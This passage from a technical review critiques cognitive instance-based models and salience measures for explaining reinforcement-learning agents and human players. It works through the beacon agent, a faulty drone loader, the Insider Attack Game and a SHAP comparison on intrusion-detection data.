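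Somers and colleagues suggest that a system could use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are, to decide whether an agent has a concept. The entropy calculated from their table is about 0.01 bits for green-only layouts and close to 1 bit, the value for a coin toss, for both kinds of two-beacon layout. But it is 0.62 bits for orange-only layouts, which they count as a category the agent has, attributing the stray answers to noise. An automatic system would need a threshold between 0.62 and about 0.95 bits, and data from one agent is not enough to set it.

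### What the plot and the layer can miss

As a check, the researchers plotted the layer's activity with t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map, designed to keep similar items close together. The plot showed three clusters instead of four: green only, orange only, and both beacons. Blocked and clear layouts overlapped completely. Somers and colleagues say this confirms the model's result.

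The plot's agreement with the model falls short of confirmation, because both depend on which lists of activity are close together in the same layer and can easily miss the same things. t-SNE can also hide groups that are present in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) describes earlier evidence of such false negatives, in which well-separated groups don't show up in the plot. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) attributes overlaps of this kind to crowding, since a flat map has too little room for all the distances in the original data.

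Measuring closeness across all 256 numbers can hide a distinction, as an invented example shows. Suppose the numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and blocking raises one of them by 3. Anyone who knew which number to look at could identify a blocked layout about 93% of the time. But the squared distance between two typical lists is about 512, and a difference in blocking adds only 9 to it on average. With ten stored instances of each kind, the closest one would be of the right kind only about six times in ten, so the ACT-R model would appear to be close to guessing even though the layer encoded blocking clearly.

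The network might also encode blocking somewhere other than the layer Somers and colleagues examined. They picked this 256-unit layer because it was abstract and did not depend on position. Blocking is entirely a matter of position, so this is an odd place to look for it. The agent's network copies a design from *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), in which this layer chooses the type of action, such as a click, and a separate branch chooses where on the screen to click. Going around a beacon and walking into it both begin with a click, so the layer can choose the action without distinguishing them.

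The branch that chooses the location is unlikely to encode blocking, though. In the design that Vinyals and colleagues describe, the images pass through only two layers of small filters, 5 and 3 pixels wide, before this branch. The score for clicking on a pixel therefore depends on a patch of about 7 by 7 pixels around it, which will rarely contain the unit and both beacons. If the agent's network copied this design exactly, the agent could hardly have learned to click beside the green beacon only when it was in the way. The 256-unit layer could not have changed where the agent clicked, even if it encoded blocking perfectly. This favours a version of the explanation that Somers and colleagues rejected, in which the agent can't go around the green beacon because of how its network is connected.

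The agent also uses the 256-unit layer to estimate its expected reward. An agent that always walks straight at the orange beacon earns less when green is in the way, so an accurate estimate would require the layer to distinguish blocked layouts from clear ones. The difference in estimates might be small, because they also include rewards from later layouts in the same game. Comparing the estimates for the two kinds of layout would still have been a simple test, but the paper doesn't report one.

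### Probes and causal tests

Researchers now usually search for a concept with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from a network's activity. A probe learns which numbers to weigh heavily, whereas the ACT-R model counted all 256 equally. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For every square, probes on each of the network's three layers predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes trained on the raw board did far worse, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had worked out the plan. The beacon study examined one layer and had no such baseline. Even a failed probe would not have proved its conclusion, because a more flexible probe can sometimes recover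 what a linear one misses, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

A successful probe for blocking could also mislead, because it might detect only that the orange beacon is far away. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a probe that read a robot's progress through a task. The probe was very accurate, but its output hardly changed when they swapped the object named in the instruction, so it was probably relying on the camera images alone. The equivalent check for the beacon agent would be to move the green beacon just off the path and leave everything else in place.

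Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that predicts whether a language model will answer true or false. Of the 200 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 22 were among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were in both groups changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Conversely, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found activity in an image model that strongly affected its count of objects even though probes could barely read the count from it.

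A causal test changes an agent's internal activity and checks whether its behaviour changes. Bush and colleagues added the directions their probes had learned to the Sokoban agent's activity to make it take a longer route than usual. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts to redirect the agent and 80.6% of attempts to redirect a box. Adding random directions of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

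The beacon agent is harder to test in this way because it clicks orange whether or not the path is blocked. Copying its activity from a blocked layout into a clear one could not change the click, even if the activity encoded blocking. It could still lower the expected reward, which would be good evidence that the agent registers the obstacle. If the expected reward did not fall, the agent might still register the obstacle, because changing one layer may not be enough to have an effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), replacing the activity of a single layer never changed a language model's action in 456 attempts, while replacing it in all layers always did.

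### Salience on the beacon task

In 2019, Somers and colleagues studied the same agent again, using cognitive salience. They reduced the recorded play to 20 instances, this time storing the agent's own choices. Each instance again included the network's activity, which affected how easily the model recalled that instance. They say they compared lists of activity by the angle between them (cosine similarity), "just as" in 2018, but the 2018 paper describes straight-line distance. The two measures can pick out different neighbours, so anyone repeating the 2018 study would have to try both.

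The researchers built a prototype display that shows the model's estimate for each of the three actions and, below it, the salience of green, orange and blocking. In a blocked layout, the model correctly predicted a click on orange. The orange beacon influenced that choice most, the green beacon had a small negative influence, and blocking had a larger negative one. Somers and colleagues say this makes sense for an agent that pursues the highest reward and seems unaware of the obstacle.

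The negative value for blocking does not fit that reading. It means that a click on orange becomes less likely in the model as blocking increases, but the agent clicks orange regardless of blocking. In the simplest version of this memory, with one instance for each kind of layout and straight-line similarity, the salience of blocking is zero or slightly positive. This is because the only instance that doesn't lead to orange is the green-only one, and increasing "blocking" can only make that instance harder to recall. The paper doesn't explain the negative sign. A user who took the display literally might well conclude that the agent had noticed the obstacle and was partly deterred by it.

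### The faulty supply loader

In another demonstration, Somers and colleagues wrote the faulty system themselves. A program loads a drone with supplies for a lost hiker, who may need any combination of food, water, first aid and communications equipment. It always loads food and communications equipment, never loads water, and handles first aid correctly. The researchers stored its behaviour for all 16 combinations of needs and then queried the model about a hiker who needs food and first aid but not water.

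The model gave estimates of 1 for food, 1 for communications equipment, 0 for water and 0.68 for first aid. The estimate for water looks correct because this hiker doesn't need any. The fault is visible in the salience, which is zero for every feature, so the model would predict no water even for a thirsty hiker. The estimate for first aid depends almost entirely on whether the hiker needs first aid, as it should.

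The hiker's needs have no effect on the program's answers about water or food. The salience for water is exactly zero because every stored answer is 0, which makes each term in the salience formula zero. For food, every stored answer is 1, and the terms cancel except for a rounding error, which leaves saliences of about 10⁻⁸. Somers and colleagues interpret the saliences for food as a weak influence and consider the zero for water especially significant, but the difference comes only from the arithmetic.

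The 0.68 for first aid also reflects the model more than the program, which always loads first aid when the hiker needs it. Each stored case in which the hiker needs first aid has a counterpart that is identical except that the hiker doesn't need it, and blending gives that counterpart some weight. If all 16 cases are equally easy to recall apart from their mismatches, the estimate is 1/(1 + e^(−c)), where c is the mismatch penalty divided by the temperature. An estimate of 0.68 implies a c of about 0.75. A c of 2 would give 0.88, and a c of 5 would give 0.99. A user could mistake the effect of blending for a sign that the program loads first aid unreliably.

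The paper's description of the data doesn't quite match its results. It says that the instances recorded success or failure, and that not loading water counts as a success when nobody needs it. By the same arithmetic, the estimates should have been about 0.68 for water, instead of the reported 0, and 1 for first aid, which the program always handles correctly. The reported numbers make sense only if the instances recorded what the program loaded.

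The loader is a favourable test because the data cover every combination of needs, so each feature varies independently. Real records from a drone fleet would have gaps. With only 16 cases, a person could also find these faults without a model by looking down the column for water. The method would be more useful with many features, where nobody could read the whole table, but the demonstration doesn't include such a case.

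### Reading the network or only its behaviour

The loader analysis uses no information about the program's inner workings, as Somers and colleagues state. Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues present this as an advantage in *Cognitively-Inspired Salience Computation for Intelligent Agents*, because the method needs only the features relevant to the decision and works however the agent is built. The gridworld models of Mitsopoulos and colleagues likewise used only recorded positions and moves. Of these studies, only the two on the beacon task used a network's activity. Common ground modelling therefore used internal representations at first, in a limited way, and then mostly stopped using them.

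This made the method more general and allows the same kind of model to represent a person, whose neural activity nobody has recorded. It also limits the conclusions to behaviour. The loader might omit water because of a programming error, because a sensor never reports thirst, or because the base has run out. Each cause would produce the same 16 records and the same saliences but require a different repair. The later versions of the method also cannot support a claim like the one from 2018, that an agent lacks a concept. Knowing how the agent behaves may be enough for a user deciding whether to rely on it.

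### A drone among trees

The 2019 paper's last example is a trained drone that flies to a hiker and drops a package. The drone sometimes took bizarre routes or circled the hiker many times before dropping the package, although nobody had planted a fault in it. It receives a map and a small vertical slice of the space around it, divided into five columns. The display shows each column's salience as a bar above it, so that a user could go back to the moment when the drone began to behave strangely.

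In the case shown, four columns contained trees and one was safe. The model predicted that the drone would take the safe path. The columns with trees had high salience and the safe one had low salience, which Somers and colleagues had not expected. They concluded that the drone seemed to be avoiding danger rather than seeking safety, though they noted that the result is the same.

This is a plausible reading, but they arrived at it after seeing the result, and because there was only one gap in the trees, both strategies lead to the same move. Also, because the model averages numbered moves, a column's salience is its effect on the average move number. A tree that pushed the average far to one side would therefore seem more important than a tree that ruled out a move near the middle. A better test would be to vary one column at a time and record when the real drone changed course. The paper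 also doesn't apply the display to the circling, the behaviour that most needed an explanation.

### What a known fault can validate

The loader study shows that the method can recover a fault when the data cover the relevant situations and the fault depends on a feature in the model. A method should be able to do at least this before it is given a harder test. It is less clear that the method did so in the beacon study, because the fault arose in training and the researchers knew how the agent behaved but not what its network represented. The explanation that the agent "lacks the concept" was therefore a hypothesis about the cause.

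Knowing the fault also makes it easier to choose the right features. "Blocking" was on the list because Somers and colleagues had already seen the agent run into the green beacon. Someone investigating an unfamiliar agent would have to think of that feature among many others. In a harder test, one team would plant the faults and another would look for them without knowing what they were.

Such a test should also include agents without the fault. The most informative addition to the beacon study would be an agent that does go around, with the model reading the same layer. If the model gave "go around" for blocked layouts and "click orange" for clear ones, its confusion about the first agent would be much stronger evidence that the agent lacked the concept. If the model was just as confused about the second agent, that layer would be the wrong place to look for the concept. Without this control,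 the study can't show how often the method would report a concept as missing from an agent that has it.

Planted faults also tend to be simple. The loader completely ignores the hiker's needs for three of the four supplies, so their salience is zero in every case. A program that left out water only when the hiker also needed both food and first aid would be harder to diagnose, because its profile would change from case to case and a user who looked at only one could miss the problem.

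Neither the 2018 study nor the 2019 demonstrations tested whether people understood the agents better, although COGLE later ran a user study with drones. Somers and colleagues write that the beacon display relies "on the user to create the proper inferences". To learn that the agent has no concept of blocking, the user would have to notice that "go around" is missing from its likely actions and guess why. Yet the graph beside it shows blocking as the second strongest influence on the choice.

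## Models fitted to recorded human decisions

Researchers have to judge a model of a person mainly by how well it predicts the person's recorded choices, because they can't test it by planting a fault in the person, as they can with an AI agent. The Carnegie Mellon group judged models this way in the gridworld game with the predator, which a person and a network both played, and in a simulated cyber-attack with 100 human players.

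### A person and a network in the same game

The gridworld board has 10 by 10 squares, and the predator follows three fixed rules. It normally places itself on the shortest path between the player and the goal. It chases any player who comes within two steps, and it returns to the goal once it is more than three steps away.

An expert can draw the predator away from guarding the goal by standing still two steps from it, which makes it attack. The predator heads for the square where it last saw her, so it follows her without catching her as long as she keeps moving. The other way to win is to keep dodging until the predator takes a path away from the goal.

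The human player and the network both used this trick, but the person approached the predator head on, while the network approached it diagonally. Mitsopoulos and colleagues found this difference by comparing the last seven steps of the successful games.

This difference is between one trained network and one expert, whose data came from the researchers who designed the predator and knew its rules. Another player might approach diagonally, and so might a second network trained from different starting weights. The study shows that the method can detect a difference in style between two players, but not that people and networks differ this way in general.

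The paper doesn't report how well the network's model predicts the person's moves, which would help show how distinct the two models are. The person's own model predicted about 75% of the moves correctly. If the network's model had done as well, the person's recordings would have added little.

The difference in approach also may not reflect a difference in understanding, since both players knew how to bait the predator. Mitsopoulos and colleagues suggest a deeper difference. In informal studies they saw people discover the trick too, and they think a person learns it after one or a few encounters, probably by working out how the predator will act. The memory model contains only positions and moves, so it can't represent that insight. If the predator began to chase from three steps away, a person who understood the chase might adjust after a game or two, but both models would keep predicting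 a stop at two steps until they had stored enough new games.

The study reports salience results only for the model of the network, and they are consistent with the trick. Just before the network stood still, the angle to the goal had the most influence on its choice of direction. When it stood still, the distance to the predator had far more influence than the other features. In their later journal article, Mitsopoulos and colleagues present salience techniques for models of both the human and the AI, with examples from StarCraft II and a gridworld. The article's abstract reports no results from directly comparing a person's profile with an agent's.

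### The Insider Attack Game

Cranford and colleagues were the first to apply cognitive salience to a human experiment, in 2020. They used the Insider Attack Game, in which the player is a company employee who tries to steal data from one of six computers. Two security analysts watch one computer each. For each computer, the player sees the reward for a successful attack, the penalty for getting caught, and the probability that an analyst is watching.

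After she picks a computer, a message may warn her that an analyst is watching. She can continue and win or lose points, or withdraw and score zero. She plays four rounds of 25 trials, with six new computers in each round.

Some of the warnings are bluffs. The defence always warns her when an analyst is watching, and it also warns her on some unwatched computers. *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for the rate of bluffing, which is set so that attacking after a warning earns zero points on average. For example, one computer in the first round has a reward of 8 points, a penalty of 5 and an analyst watching 51% of the time. Over 100 visits, a player who attacked after every warning would meet the analyst 51 times and lose 255 points. The defence would bluff on about 32 of the other 49 visits, and attacking on those would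 win the 255 points back.

In theory, a perfectly rational attacker withdraws after every warning and attacks on only a third of trials. Human players attacked on about 80%. Attacking after a warning and withdrawing are worth the same on average, so the game gives players little reason to use the warning, and their higher attack rate doesn't mean that they played badly. The theory predicts withdrawal because it assumes that a rational player breaks the tie in the defender's favour.

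The cognitive model uses blending to estimate the outcome of attacking each computer, and picks the computer with the highest estimate. It then makes a new estimate based on whether there is a warning, and attacks if this estimate is above zero. After each trial it stores two instances, one for the expected outcome and one for the actual outcome.

In *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), removing the stored expectations from the model reduced its attack rate from about 79% of trials to 49%. An optimistic expectation stays in memory even after the attack fails, and it makes the next attack more likely. The researchers see this as a source of confirmation bias.

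### How closely the model matches people as a group

The researchers compared 100 people recruited online with 1,000 runs of the model. The share who attacked on each trial typically differed between people and model by about four percentage points (a root-mean-square error of 0.04), and the correlation across trials was 0.73. The model also reproduced the differences between players. About 40% of people, and a similar share of the runs, attacked on at least 95% of trials. The model used ACT-R's default settings for decay, noise and the mismatch penalty, with no separate settings for each person.

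The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Every player faced the same schedule of analysts and warnings, so attacks rose and fell together as warnings became rarer or more common. The correlation between the chance of a warning and the chance of an attack was −0.84 for people and −0.89 for the model. Multiplying these gives 0.75, so if people and the model had faced the same chance of a warning on each trial, their shared reaction to warnings would have been enough to produce a correlation of about 0.73. This calculation is rough, because people and the model did not always choose the same computers. It suggests that the correlation arises mostly because both attack less often after a warning.

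The small error is more impressive, but the researchers revised the model after collecting these people's choices. An early version also used the reward, the penalty and the monitoring probability when deciding whether to continue an attack. It attacked heavily monitored computers too rarely and lightly monitored ones too often. The researchers removed these features from that decision, partly to improve the fit and partly because the warning message covers the computers on the screen. Both reasons are sensible, but the revised model can't show whether these features influence a person's decision to continue.

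### The salience of simulated attackers

Cranford and colleagues calculated salience for the runs of the model, which they also call players, and not for the people themselves.

When the simulated players chose a computer, the reward, penalty and monitoring probability soon had about the same salience, which then fell over the four rounds. The defence gives all the computers in a round the same expected value, so these features don't help players pick a better target. Cranford and colleagues conclude that the players gradually learned this without an explicit rule in the model.

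The way the researchers averaged the saliences probably contributed to the decline. When players have only a few memories, a lucky win on a high-reward computer can make reward seem important to one player, while an unlucky loss there can make it seem important in the opposite direction to another. The researchers averaged the absolute values, so these opposite effects added up instead of cancelling. As players gain experience, such accidents even out and the average falls. This is a kind of learning, and Cranford and colleagues had predicted it. For future work, they suggest using computers of unequal value, which would be a stronger test because useful features should keep their salience while useless ones lose it.

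Absolute values also make the players' preferences harder to interpret. Players whose most salient feature was the penalty tended to choose computers with higher penalties, which also had higher rewards. Someone told that a player "relies most on the penalty" would probably expect her to avoid high penalties.

For the decision to continue, the researchers compared aggressive players, who attacked on at least 95% of trials, with more cautious ones. A warning had less salience for the aggressive players. The absence of a warning had about the same salience for both groups in the first round, but more for the aggressive players in later rounds. By the fourth round, aggressive players who saw a warning expected to gain about 1.43 points, which is the true average gain from attacking regardless of warnings. Cautious players who saw a warning expected about zero, which is the true average gain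 from attacking after a warning.

Cranford and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how strongly players weigh the warning, which then affects what they recall. But every run used the same mismatch penalties, so no player had a lasting tendency to weigh warnings less than others did. The differences must come from the players' accumulated memories and from random noise.

A simplified calculation shows how. Warnings appear on about two-thirds of trials. A player who always attacks therefore stores two attacks with a warning for every one without. A player who attacks after half the warnings, and whenever there is none, stores equal numbers. Suppose that the average outcomes of both kinds of attack are the same for both players. With the study's settings, a mismatch on the warning multiplies the weight of a memory by e^(−2.5), or about 0.08. The salience of the warning is then proportional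 to the probability of recalling an attack with a warning times the probability of recalling one without:

| | Always attacks | Attacks after half the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shown | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| No warning | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The differences between the players go in the same directions as those in the study, although both players treat warnings in exactly the same way. A lower salience can therefore result from attacking more often after warnings, rather than cause those attacks. The calculation leaves out decay, noise and the stored expectations, so it doesn't prove that this happened in the full model.

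### Fitting the model to one person

A group of simulated players can resemble a group of people even if no run matches any one person. Each run has its own lucky and unlucky trials, so it drifts away from the person it is supposed to represent. The 2020 signalling study corrected this by tracing each person's actions and outcomes.

The model stores expectations as well as outcomes, so the researchers also had to estimate what the person had expected, which they call knowledge-tracing. If the model expected to win but the person withdrew, they inferred that she had expected to lose and stored the computer's penalty as her expectation. If the model expected to lose but she attacked, they stored the reward. The estimate is crude, since someone who withdraws from a computer with a penalty of 10 may have expected to lose only one or two points.

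The traced model predicted between 86% and 91% of choices on average, depending on the round. The researchers also compared each person's overall attack rate with that of the model that traced her, and the model's rates accounted for 95% of the variation between people (r² = 0.95). This figure applies only to the overall rates, though Thomson and colleagues later cite it as the model's accuracy in predicting an attacker's decisions in real time.

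A simple rule that always predicts a person will repeat her previous choice could match those rates even better. Its predictions are her own choices shifted by one trial, so over 100 trials its attack rate can differ from hers by only about one percentage point, and its r² would be close to 1. But if she attacked at random on 80% of trials, the rule would predict only 68% of her individual choices correctly. A high r² for overall rates is therefore almost guaranteed for any model that keeps copying a person's actions into its memory.

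The agreement on individual choices is better evidence, but it also needs to be compared with a baseline. Predicting an attack on every trial would be right about 80% of the time. The model's predictions matched people's choices on 83% of their first trials, before it was given any of their choices in the game. Tracing seems to have added several percentage points to this, a modest gain. The model also fitted a few people poorly, with agreement not far above 60%.

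The researchers could have tested how much of the gain is specific to the individual by predicting each person's choices with a model that had traced somebody else. If that model did as well as the one that had traced the person, tracing would be capturing how people in general respond to the game. The group has published its data and model code, so others could run this comparison.

### Different memory settings for people and AI agents

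The comparison depends on shared mechanisms, but the group doesn't always set them the same way for people and AI agents. In Cranford and colleagues' model of human attackers, memories fade at the usual decay rate of 0.5, whereas the group's models of reinforcement learning agents leave out recency and frequency.

This choice makes sense for each model separately but can create a false difference between the two. Suppose a person and an AI have played exactly the same games and made exactly the same moves. Each memory contains these four invented instances:

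| Recorded | Predator distance | Goal angle | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine games ago | 0.2 | 0.5 | wait |
| Nine games ago | 0.8 | 0.5 | move |
| One game ago | 0.5 | 0.2 | wait |
| One game ago | 0.5 | 0.8 | move |

In the older game, the players' choice varied with the distance to the predator. In the recent game, it varied with the angle to the goal. Now suppose both features have a value of 0.4, the mismatch penalty is 2 and the temperature is 1. Without decay, all four instances start out equally easy to recall. With decay, the older ones have only a third of the weight of the recent ones. The models then give these results:

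| | AI, without decay | Person, with decay |
|---|---|---|
| Blended value for waiting | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Salience of predator distance | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Salience of goal angle | −0.48 | −0.72 |

Both models predict waiting with the same confidence. But the AI seems to rely equally on both features, while the person seems to rely three times as much on the goal angle. A system that compared these profiles might tell her that the AI pays more attention to the predator than she does, although their records are identical. Checking the models' predictions in this situation would not reveal the problem.

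The difference could still be real, because the recent game should influence the person more if her memory does fade in this way. But the decay rate of 0.5 is a default, not a measurement of her memory. A researcher could estimate the person's decay rate by testing whether recent outcomes predict her choices better than older ones, and could also calculate her profile with and without decay. Any difference from the AI that disappears without decay depends on memory, and an explanation should not present it as a disagreement about which features matter.

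Settings other than decay can also vary. Mitsopoulos and colleagues describe no decay for either player in the gridworld study, so this particular problem does not seem to arise there. However, they searched for good settings for both models and don't report whether the two ended up with the same ones. Thomson and colleagues kept decay at 0.5 for a model that classifies network traffic, so decay isn't used only in models of people.

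Comparing the listed values can also be misleading. The mismatch penalty is 2.5 in Thomson and colleagues' model and 1.0 in the attacker model, but the first model scores a difference in category as −1 and the second as −2.5, so both reduce the match score by 2.5 for such a difference. The settings don't cancel this way for numeric features.

### Whether the model weighs features as the person does

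A later experiment with the Insider Attack Game suggests that the model of a person may not use the features she uses, even if the settings are identical. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues tried to make attackers take the warnings more seriously. When someone attacked too often after warnings, the defence stopped bluffing for a block of ten trials, so every attack after a warning failed. The model predicted that most players would learn from these losses and attack less.

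About 44% of the 99 people attacked on at least 95% of trials, even though the defence gave them almost nothing but truthful warnings. The model was accurate for the other 56% but not for this group, so the new scheme protected the computers only slightly better than the old one and much less well than the model had predicted.

After the game, the researchers asked the players how they had responded to warnings. Almost 23% of the aggressive players said they had ignored them, and about 10% said they had always attacked. None of the other players reported ignoring the warnings. When the researchers then removed the warning from the model's decision, the model attacked on 96% of trials and closely matched the aggressive players.

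The original model had also produced the right share of aggressive players in the earlier experiment, when it did use the warning. Some simulated players in that experiment attacked almost every time because they had won often and expected to win again. A person who attacked as often might have had the same reason, or she might never have considered the warning. Her choices would look the same either way, but a model of her would give the warning a salience above zero in the first case and exactly zero in the second. The researchers could tell the two explanations apart only when they changed how the warnings worked.

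The survey also casts doubt on removing the monitoring probability from the model of the decision to continue. About 12% of the less aggressive players said they withdrew when this probability was high. The model can't represent this behaviour, even if it fits the group well.

These reports are useful because they don't depend on the model, but people can't always say what influenced them. Only about a third of the aggressive players gave one of the two answers that directly suggest they disregarded the warning. Because the survey question was open-ended, some players who ignored the warning may have described another part of their strategy.

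Cranford and colleagues say future experiments with people should check their salience results. The most direct check would change one feature at a time. In the attack game, a researcher could show the same computer with a monitoring probability of 30% on some trials and 40% on others. In the gridworld, the researcher could move the predator without changing the direction of the goal, then ask the player for the next move. The researcher would fit the model without these trials, then compare the change it predicts with the change in the person's choices.

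Measuring this for one person takes many trials. Suppose a change in the monitoring probability lowers a player's attack rate from 80% to 70%. A researcher would need about 290 trials at each probability to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level. The attack game has only 100 trials, and the player's strategy may change as she learns. Pooling many players' results would require far fewer trials from each, but it would measure the average player's reliance on the feature, which may differ from that of the person who needs the explanation.

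The gridworld is more practical for this purpose because a player can judge a single position without playing a whole game. At five seconds per position, a player would need about 50 minutes to judge 580 positions. A researcher could reduce the number by first fitting several models with different features and settings. If the models predict the same choices for a person but assign different saliences, the researcher could test only the positions for which they predict different responses to the change.

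## Comparison with SHAP, a standard measure of feature importance

Measures of feature importance are much easier to check on an AI system than on a person, because a researcher can query the AI as often as she likes. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the obvious measure to compare with cognitive salience. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and it is now widely used. Thomson, Cranford and Lebiere have compared SHAP with cognitive salience on records of computer network traffic.

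### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP starts from a baseline, the model's average prediction when no feature values are known. It adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected prediction. The change usually depends on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

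Suppose there are M features. Write S for a set of features that doesn't include feature i, and v(S) for the expected prediction given only the features in S. The SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Take an invented intrusion detector that estimates the probability that a network connection is an attack, using the connection's speed and size. The estimate is 10% with neither feature, 30% with speed alone, 20% with size alone and 80% with both. There are two possible orders:

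| Order | Contribution of speed (points) | Contribution of size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, then size | 20 | 50 |
| Size, then speed | 60 | 10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 40 | 30 |

The two SHAP values add up to 70 percentage points, the difference between the baseline of 10% and the prediction of 80%. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The baseline and the contributions add up to the prediction. A missing feature contributes nothing. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, that feature's value does not fall.

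The proof takes v as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the researcher still has to choose it and that the choice matters. Suppose a detector outputs the value of feature A and ignores feature B, but B always equals A in the data. Both are 1 in half of the connections and 0 in the rest, so when both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above the baseline. If the researcher averages over connections that actually occur, knowing B is as good as knowing A, and SHAP assigns 0.25 to each. If she varies the two independently, SHAP assigns 0.5 to A and 0 to B for the same detector.

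### One model, two different answers

SHAP values describe how a prediction came to differ from the average, whereas cognitive salience describes what a small change would do now. The AI's memory in the constructed predator game shows how far apart these can be. That model relies only on predator distance. If the baseline is its average prediction over the two positions in its memory, with the predator at 0.2 and 0.8, the results are:

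| Predator distance | Blended value for waiting | Cognitive salience of distance | SHAP value of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0 | +0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | −0.86 | +0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | −0.86 | −0.19 |

With the predator at 0.5, the prediction equals the average, so there is no difference for SHAP to divide among the features, even though a small movement of the predator affects the prediction most at this point. At 0.1 the salience is zero, but SHAP correctly attributes the agent's waiting to the predator's closeness. SHAP is therefore better for explaining why the agent is standing still so close to a predator, while salience is more useful for judging whether the agent would react if the predator at 0.5 took a step.

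The signs of saliences and SHAP values also mean different things. The salience is the same at 0.3 and 0.7, because a more distant predator makes waiting less likely at both, but the SHAP value is positive at 0.3 and negative at 0.7. A correlation between raw saliences and raw SHAP values would therefore be hard to interpret.

Lundberg and Lee's result for linear models suggests a fairer comparison. If the features are independent, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its current value and its average. Salience corresponds to the weight, so a researcher can multiply it by the same difference. At a feature value of 0.3, this gives −0.86 × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.17, close to the SHAP value of 0.19. At 0.1, it still gives zero, while the SHAP value is 0.27. This gap arises because the model's response is curved, so converting the units can't remove it.

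SHAP also depends on the cases used to calculate the baseline. If all of them had the predator at 0.2, the baseline would be 0.77 and the SHAP value at 0.3 would change from +0.19 to −0.08. This matters for common ground modelling because a person and an AI will usually have met different situations. If the researcher took the baseline cases from each player's own games, two identical models could have different SHAP profiles, so she would need to use the same cases for both.

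*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, a SHAP value of zero does not reliably show that a feature makes no difference. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that drew that conclusion about rules for admitting patients. Many models share the same SHAP values but respond differently to a change in a feature. Someone who has only the SHAP values therefore cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess about whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to that feature at all.

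Simple derivatives answer these questions for very small changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge, but become unreliable for larger ones. This supports cognitive salience only as an account of the memory model, because a researcher calculates it on that copy of the classifier, whereas she can run SHAP on the classifier itself. For some classifiers the difference is large. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, changes its output in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A memory model of the forest has smooth slopes instead. These slopes may summarise the nearby steps reasonably well, but only if the copy is good.

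### Detecting intrusions from a few examples

In the first network study, Thomson and colleagues (2024) tested how well the memory model could detect attacks from very few examples. Rather than copying a classifier, they stored connections from the UNSW-NB15 dataset with their true labels, either normal or one of nine types of attack.

With one example of each type of attack and nine of normal traffic, the model distinguished attacks from normal traffic about 71% of the time. According to the abstract, it used only eight features, and its accuracy rose to over 85% with up to 100 times as many samples. The results in the body of the paper only go up to 50 examples per type of attack, where accuracy was 83%. Accuracy in naming the type of attack rose from 48% with one example of each type to 65% with 50.

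A random forest and a single decision tree did much better with the full training set of over 175,000 connections, at about 96% for detection and 86% for naming the type. Thomson and colleagues also trained them on only 180 connections and describe the results as "almost identical to the cognitive model". The figures are 83.2% and 75.3%, apparently for detection and type. But the cognitive model scored 73% and 50% with 180 connections, and reached 83% for detection only with 900. With the same amount of data, it was closer to logistic regression, a simple statistical method that scored 74.3% and 44.9%. It did far better than the two neural networks, which often failed to train on so little data.

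In the one run that the paper breaks down by category, detection accuracy was 83.7%, but the model missed about 21% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on about 11% of normal connections. Outside the large "generic" category, it named the right type for only about a fifth of the attacks. Because of these errors, an explanation of the model's decision will quite often explain a mistake.

Explaining mistakes is one of the purposes Thomson and colleagues had in mind. They loaded the whole training set into the memory, took 5,000 test connections, and averaged the saliences separately for right and wrong classifications. Two features stood out:

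- "dload", the rate at which the destination sends data, had too much influence when the model misclassified attacks. It also had a strong influence when the model correctly recognised normal traffic.
- "sttl", a counter that limits how many steps a packet can travel through the network, had too little influence when the model misclassified attacks.

The paper suggests that removing dload and giving sttl more weight could improve the detection of attacks, but that dload should stay because it is useful for normal traffic. This is a sensible use of salience, since an overall ranking would hide that one feature helps with one class and hurts with another. The paper doesn't report any attempt to change the weights, so it is unclear whether dload caused the errors or merely had unusual values in the connections that were hard to classify.

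### Where salience and the random forest disagreed

The random forest also ranked sttl first and ranked dload sixth. Its second most important feature was "sbytes", the number of bytes the source sends, which was not among the 20 most salient features in the cognitive model. Thomson and colleagues leave this difference for further research.

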